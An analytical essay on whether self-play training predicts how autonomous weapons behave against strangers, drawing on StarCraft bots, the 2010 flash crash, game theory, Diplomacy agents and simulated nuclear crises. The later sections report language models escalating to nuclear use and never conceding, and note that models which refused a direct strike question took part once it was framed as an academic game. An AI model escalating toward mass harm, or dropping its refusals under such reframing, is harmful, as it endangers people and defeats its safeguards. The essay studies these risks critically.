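The closest competitive test comes from StarCraft tournaments between independently written programs, or bots. The conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE) runs one of the best known, which uses Brood War, an expansion of the original StarCraft. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* (2026) lists scripting, planning and opponent modelling among the techniques the competition is meant to showcase, which means many of the bots need not resemble AlphaStar.

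The first contest, in 2010, had 26 entrants, and the organiser ran every game by hand on two laptops, according to AIIDE. By 2015, AIIDE could play 20,788 games in two weeks on 12 machines. Every bot plays every other bot as many times as possible, so the final rankings depend less on luck.

In 2010 the bots couldn't save information about their opponents between matches. The organisers then planned to allow this but dropped the plan, partly because of problems with shared files on the network. According to the contest's *Revised Rules*, the organisers would instead erase the bots' stored data between rounds.

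Bots can now learn between rounds. AIIDE's *Tournament Rules* (2025) let each bot write to files during a game, but the bot can read what it wrote only after all the bots have played one another on the current map. A bot might record that an early attack failed against a certain opponent and try a different plan in the next round. GIST CILab's *2023 Rules* (2023) use the same system for another StarCraft contest. AIIDE warns developers that careless file names will overwrite earlier results, erasing what a bot has learned.

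A bot can lose without being outplayed if it crashes StarCraft, pauses the game, or runs too slowly. It is too slow if it takes at least ten seconds on one step, at least one second on each of ten steps, or at least 55 milliseconds on each of 320 steps. After an hour of game time, the game's built-in score decides the winner.

AIIDE's rules and game totals don't show how often failures such as crashes decide a game, but the organisers publish the replays and source code, so researchers could count the cases. Even a modest crash rate can matter. Suppose a bot would win 55% of its games against a rival if it never crashed. If it crashes in 10% of games, regardless of who is ahead, it wins only 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, and so loses slightly more often than it wins despite having the better strategy.

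Rankings can also mislead when some bots reliably beat particular opponents. Suppose bot A beats bot B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each bot wins half its games overall, so they rank as equals even though every pairing is lopsided. A league average is therefore of little use to an army that faces one particular enemy. AIIDE's total number of games doesn't show whether such cycles are as common among its bots as they were in AlphaStar's league.

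These bots meet under much easier conditions than opposing weapons would. Their developers know the exact version of the game, the operating system and the time limits, and can study rivals' code from earlier years. The organisers also disqualify bots that attempt banned exploits, whereas nobody could disqualify a drone in a war for using a trick its enemy hadn't expected. The tournament rules allow eight known bugs and tricks, including stacking air units on top of one another, but ban others, such as stacking ground units.

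### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems start or intensify before people can stop it. Writers who warn of one often prefer an example from finance, the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading systems reacted to one another. The fullest official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staff of the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

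Much of the account concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets were already falling that day, partly because of the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 pm the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55%. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of what happened next, in New York time:

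- At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, were among the buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.
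- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts among themselves. They traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
- At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when it resumed, and soon began to recover.

The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Under its 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts that traders traded among themselves would alone lead it to sell about 2,400 more. But those traders had increased their holdings by only 200 contracts, so the trading volume greatly overstated demand. The program misread volume much as the Hanabi agents misread hints.

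The fall spread to ordinary shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC. At its lowest it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, and it ended the day down 3.2%.

Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices fell, and some firms left the market completely. With few real offers remaining, some shares sold for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Those extreme prices came from placeholder offers that traders never expected anyone to accept.

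People still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, quotes CME's reply that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. But a fairly small share of trading can still overwhelm the available buyers.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Together, they and other short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. A chain reaction therefore doesn't require a system to malfunction or suddenly behave differently.

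### Where the comparison with war fails

The flash crash is better evidence than self-play in one respect, because different firms had built the systems for their own purposes. But it wasn't a first meeting, since high-frequency traders dealt with one another every day. If systems that interact every day can still produce a surprise, weapons that have never met could too. On the other hand, the market had many ordinary days before the crash. The same mutual fund company had previously sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using people as well as programs that took price into account.

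The traders also used a common exchange with published rules. CME could stop everyone at once, without any firm's permission. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, so a person could not have stepped in in time. Opposing armies have no such exchange. They could agree on a way to halt an encounter, but they would have to arrange it beforehand and trust each other to use it.

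Stopping only some of the systems can make things worse. CME's pause gave buyers time to return, but when individual firms stopped trading ordinary shares, they left everyone else with fewer buyers. A weapon that stops when it meets something unfamiliar might prevent a pointless fight, or it might leave its ship undefended against a real attack.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. This undid many of the most absurd results, though investors could still lose money on trades with smaller price differences. If an autonomous weapon sank a ship, nobody could reverse the loss in this way.

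Regulators could also study the trading records and change the rules. They soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved by 10% within five minutes. When prices plunged in March 2020, the exchanges used market-wide pauses of 15 minutes, and the MWCB Working Group concluded that these had worked as intended. After an incident, two hostile armies would each have only their own records to learn from, and each might suspect the other of having caused it on purpose.

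### What can be predicted about an encounter

If opposing armies use autonomous weapons, some will meet in combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose each side has ten types of weapon and uses five software versions of each. That makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairings, and neither side can test any of them properly without the other's software. Every software update creates more pairings.

It is much harder to predict which pairings will go wrong, or how. Agents playing Overcooked sometimes collided with their partners and other times stood waiting for them. During the flash crash, the same shortage of real offers let some shares sell for a penny and others for $100,000. Similarly, an interceptor that misreads an enemy drone could attack or wait at the wrong time.

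An army can look for such failures by having several independent teams build opponents for its weapon without sharing code or simulators. If the weapon fires at a harmless drone from one of those teams, its designers have found a mistake they can fix. If it handles every team's opponents well, the army has reason for some confidence, but the enemy's drone will come from a team that didn't take part.

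## War has political stakes and outcomes in which both sides lose

Chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are zero-sum games, so no result can be bad for both sides, but an armed clash can leave both sides worse off than they were before it started.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. It applies to games with two players, a finite number of strategies and scores that always add up to zero. Every such game has a value, *v*, which is the first player's average score when both sides play ideally. Each player also has at least one strategy, often a random mixture of moves, that guarantees a result at least this good for them, whatever the opponent does. If u(p, q) is the first player's average score when that player uses strategy p and the opponent uses q, then:

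max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)] = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to commit first. Going first is no disadvantage if the player commits only to the right probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can announce that they will choose each hand at random a third of the time without helping the opponent, although showing the hand itself early would let the opponent win. In the jamming example, *v* was a 50% success rate for the attacker, and the defender could have announced its policy in advance without raising that rate.

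This makes self-play a sensible way to prepare for Go. If there are several optimal strategies, it doesn't matter which one each side has learned, since every pairing gives the same average result. Training may not find an optimal strategy, though, as KataGo's losses showed.

The guarantee depends on the two players' scores being exact opposites. When they are, the opponent's best move is also the one that hurts the player most, so a player who prepares for the worst has also prepared for a sensible opponent. In a mixed-motive game, the opponent's best move may help both sides.

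### Two patrol drones

Suppose two patrol drones from hostile countries meet over disputed water, and each can hold fire or shoot. If both hold fire, nothing happens. If only one shoots, its side destroys a drone but starts a crisis. If both shoot, each side loses a drone and there is still a crisis. The table gives drone A's points first.

| | B holds | B shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
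| **A shoots** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *h* be the probability that the other drone holds. On average, holding earns 4*h* and shooting earns 3*h* + (1 − *h*), which is 1 + 2*h*. Holding is therefore the better choice when *h* is above one half, and the two choices tie at exactly one half.

The encounter has two stable outcomes, one where both drones hold and one where both shoot. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. (There is a third, in which each drone holds half the time, but a small change on either side tips it towards one of the others.)

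A cautious designer may choose shooting because it guarantees at least 1 point, and no strategy guarantees more. But if both sides do this, they get 1 point each when they could have had 4. Holding is also part of an equilibrium, and a better one, but a drone that holds earns nothing against one that shoots. An equilibrium strategy protects its user against every opponent in a zero-sum game, but here it works only if the other side is playing the same equilibrium.

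Higher stakes make holding fire harder to justify. If being shot without shooting back scores −4 instead of 0, perhaps because the drone carries secret equipment, holding fire makes sense only when the other side does so at least five times out of six.

Scored as a game, the same encounter gives each drone its own points minus the other's. If both hold or both shoot, each scores 0. If only one shoots, it scores +3 and the other −3. Shooting is 3 points better than holding whatever the other drone does (3 instead of 0 if the other holds, 0 instead of −3 if it shoots), so a system trained on this score will always shoot. Two such systems will get 1 point each in the original table, but their training score will be 0, the same as if both had held.

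OpenAI subtracted the other team's rewards in Dota, where this did no harm because one team had to win and the other had to lose. The drones' designers could avoid the problem by training on each side's own points, but then the result of self-play would depend on how the copies behaved at the start. If both initially hold 60% of the time, holding earns more and training will reinforce it, but if they start at 40%, training will lead them to shoot. Two armies could each train competently and still end up with drones that behave differently, and the side whose drones had learned to hold would get 0.

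### Clausewitz, Schelling and Fearon

The points in the table are invented, but three well-known theories of war explain why real encounters can have this shape.

Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues a state's policy by other means. The political aim determines how much a state should sacrifice and for how long, and once the sacrifice exceeds the value of the aim, the state should make peace. An army can therefore win a battle without advancing its government's aim. In the Tet offensive of 1968, American and South Vietnamese forces drove back the attackers nearly everywhere, but the fighting deepened American doubts about the war. In Dota, a team wins by destroying the enemy's central building, and there is no political aim against which to weigh its losses.

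The economist Thomas Schelling went further in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated pure conflict, where the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would hardly arise even in war, except in a war of extermination. Most enemies are also bargaining, because each wants its own way but both want to avoid certain kinds of damage. In Schelling's example of how this goes wrong, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The patrol drones are in the same position but have less time to communicate.

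In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war does both sides so much damage. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, state A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, so a war means that bargaining has failed.

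Fearon gave three reasons why states might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. They have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff about it, they may not trust each other to keep an agreement, and some things are hard to divide. Secret weapons make the first problem worse. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A believes it would win 80% of the time and B believes it would win 60% of the time, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50, which is more than there is to share. Neither side can easily correct the other's estimate of its autonomous weapons without revealing how to beat them.

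Some Chinese military theorists have hoped that AI would help with the political side of war. China Brief's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* explains "war control", which means precisely adjusting the scope and intensity of fighting to serve national policy without, for example, endangering the country's survival or economy. The article describes war control as an aspiration that had not become doctrine. In 2019 Li Minghai, a senior colonel at China's National Defense University, predicted that superior algorithms would forecast the battlefield quickly and accurately. But war control also requires knowing the enemy's intentions and likely reactions. AlphaZero did not need that knowledge, because the minimax guarantee holds whatever the opponent intends.

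### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy is a direct test of self-play outside two-player zero-sum games. Seven players compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if its order names that exact attack, so players need allies and have to coordinate with them. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages.

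Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. They first used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the minimax theorem applies. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% of the available points, after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand, which makes this a tougher test than Lee Sedol's five games against AlphaGo. DORA was still far from optimal, since a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

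In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot were earlier programs that learned from human games. The agent in the last row also started from human games, then improved through reinforcement learning.

| Single agent | Score among six DipNets | Score among six SearchBots | Score among six DORAs |
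|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| Agent started from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A DORA playing among SearchBots scored less than an equal share, but a SearchBot playing among DORAs did even worse. Which was the better player therefore depended on who else was playing. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly when each played among copies of the other, scoring 3.2% and 7.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two runs had settled into different equilibria through self-play. For example, if one group habitually attacks a province from the north with support from the west, an outsider who supports an attack from the south achieves nothing.

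Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum because the players share a fixed total. The minimax theorem doesn't cover it because there are more than two players, and any two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. This makes the game closer to alliance politics than to the patrol drone example, in which both sides could lose. Experiments with Diplomacy still confirm that a policy can be excellent in one equilibrium and poor in another, and that a system can't learn from more self-play which equilibrium strangers will be playing.

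Researchers addressed this by using human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes methods that improve a policy through planning while penalising it for straying from human play. Meta's Cicero, which the company presented in the journal *Science* in November 2022, used the same idea in the full game, in which players exchange messages. It learned from about 40,000 recorded human games how to write to other players. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

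Cicero's success shows that a machine can learn to cooperate and compete with strangers if it has enough records of how they behave. No army has records of 40,000 crises with its main rival, and no records exist of crises involving autonomous weapons that neither side has yet used.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises more often than any other kind of AI. These models learn mainly from text and are more likely to advise a commander than to steer a drone, so their behavior is indirect evidence about weapons. But the simulated crises do include outcomes that would be terrible for everyone.

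*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In each run, copies of one model governed eight invented countries and chose actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced all of those models.

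In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

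In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession or withdrawal but never did. The most accommodating choice they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, in 6.9% of their decisions.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. In one scenario, the models read that whichever side struck first would probably survive.

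Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, a category that includes threats and other signals as well as actual use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents 25% as the rate after nuclear use, but that rate was lower, at 18% in the main text of Payne's paper and 14% in an appendix.

The headline figures also cause confusion, because the paper reports 95% for two different things. In 95% of games both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in 95% at least one side used one. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), leads with the signalling figure but quotes Payne giving 95% for tactical nuclear use.

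### What the game rewarded

Payne considers several explanations for the models' behaviour, including that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that their training made concessions hard for them to choose. The rules of the game may also explain it. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that got 5 points ahead won outright. Payne explains that territory stands for strategic advantage in general and that "one side's gain is the other's loss".

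This is the patrol drones' second scoring method. The simulation reduced both sides' forces as the fighting intensified, but those losses didn't decide who won. An outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. All 21 games had a winner. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the actions, but they could follow the territorial balance. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear campaign by noting that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)".

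A model that never conceded was therefore playing this game sensibly, so the complete absence of concessions is less surprising than Payne finds it. The results are still worrying, because somebody could easily score a real system in a similar way. But they are much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it were instructed to count the damage to its own country.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes a related complaint about the simulated accidents. Each time a side took an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, but it never substituted a milder one. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. In two cases, an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack, and in the other, Gemini chose it deliberately.

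Payne reports this, but elsewhere he uses the same two cases as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far, so the critic is right to object. The accidents matter less for the rest of the results, since there were 46 in about 650 decisions. Still, a nuclear threat was only one step below a nuclear strike, and some of the strikes may have been accidents too.

The post also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure because an average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of games would include at least one. A rate per game is the right measure for someone who fears even a single nuclear strike, but it overstates how readily the models used nuclear weapons.

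The same scenario could also turn out very differently depending on which models played it. In a crisis about the loyalty of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of a strategic strike within 16 turns. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns and never went beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. These are single games, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. But they fit the patrol-drone example, where restraint works if both sides practise it but loses to a side that doesn't.

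Jensen and colleagues removed the opponent and the territorial score. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions to a real country. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers. When the researchers gave the models the same prompt five times, shuffling the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a crisis can't build up over a single question, but they suggest that his 95% doesn't measure a fixed preference for nuclear war.

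Small changes in presentation can matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, reports that framing the issue in terms of law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Calling a crisis a game may therefore change how a language model behaves, which is a reason for caution about all of these simulations.

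### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame that dealt more directly with autonomous forces, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. People played the United States and its allies in a future confrontation with China and North Korea. Both sides had many autonomous systems and could decide how much to leave to them.

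The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better, because a government that puts its own soldiers at risk shows that it is serious.

People in this wargame imagined what the weapons would do, and nothing ran at machine speed as the trading programs did in the flash crash. The game is therefore evidence of how informed people expect such a crisis to develop, but it can't establish how often one would get out of control. Its advantage over StarCraft is that both sides could lose. Players could want to win a clash and still want to prevent a war, so unintended escalation could count as a failure.

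### Is a single engagement zero-sum?

A proponent of the game analogy can accept all of this and reply that it concerns governments, while weapons are used in individual engagements. In the last few seconds before a missile either hits a ship or doesn't, the attacker and the defender want opposite outcomes and have nothing to bargain about. On this view, self-play is a perfectly good way to train the ship's gun, and the political questions can be left to politicians.

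The reply is largely right about the missile, because the other side has already attacked and the ship gains very little by holding its fire. A navy would want the minimax guarantee in this case, at least for the weapons and tactics its simulator includes.

The reply fails when winning the engagement changes what happens afterwards. Suppose that by shooting down a patrol drone, one side gains 3 points and the other loses 3, but there is also a 5% risk of a war in which each side would lose 100. That risk lowers each side's average score by 5 points, leaving the shooter with −2 and the other side with −8. The shooter is still 6 points ahead, as it would be with no risk of war, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any loss that is the same for both sides. Judged by its own points, the shooter should fire only if the risk of war is below 3%, but a system scored by the difference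 would fire at any level of risk.

James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues in an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that tactical decisions always have strategic effects. That is probably too strong, since thousands of engagements in a long war change nothing beyond the battlefield. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which engagements those will be. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets in return, then called off the attack, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The Iranian missile crew had completely won its engagement, but whether the United States would strike Iran in response depended on what Trump decided afterward.

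People can settle some of these questions themselves by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, as a ship's crew does with its gun. This works best when the political situation stays stable while the weapon is active. During an all-out war, destroying one more drone barely adds to the risk, and the engagement resembles the contests that self-play prepares a system for. A day after a ceasefire, the same shot could restart the war, even though the approaching drone might look the same on the interceptor's camera.
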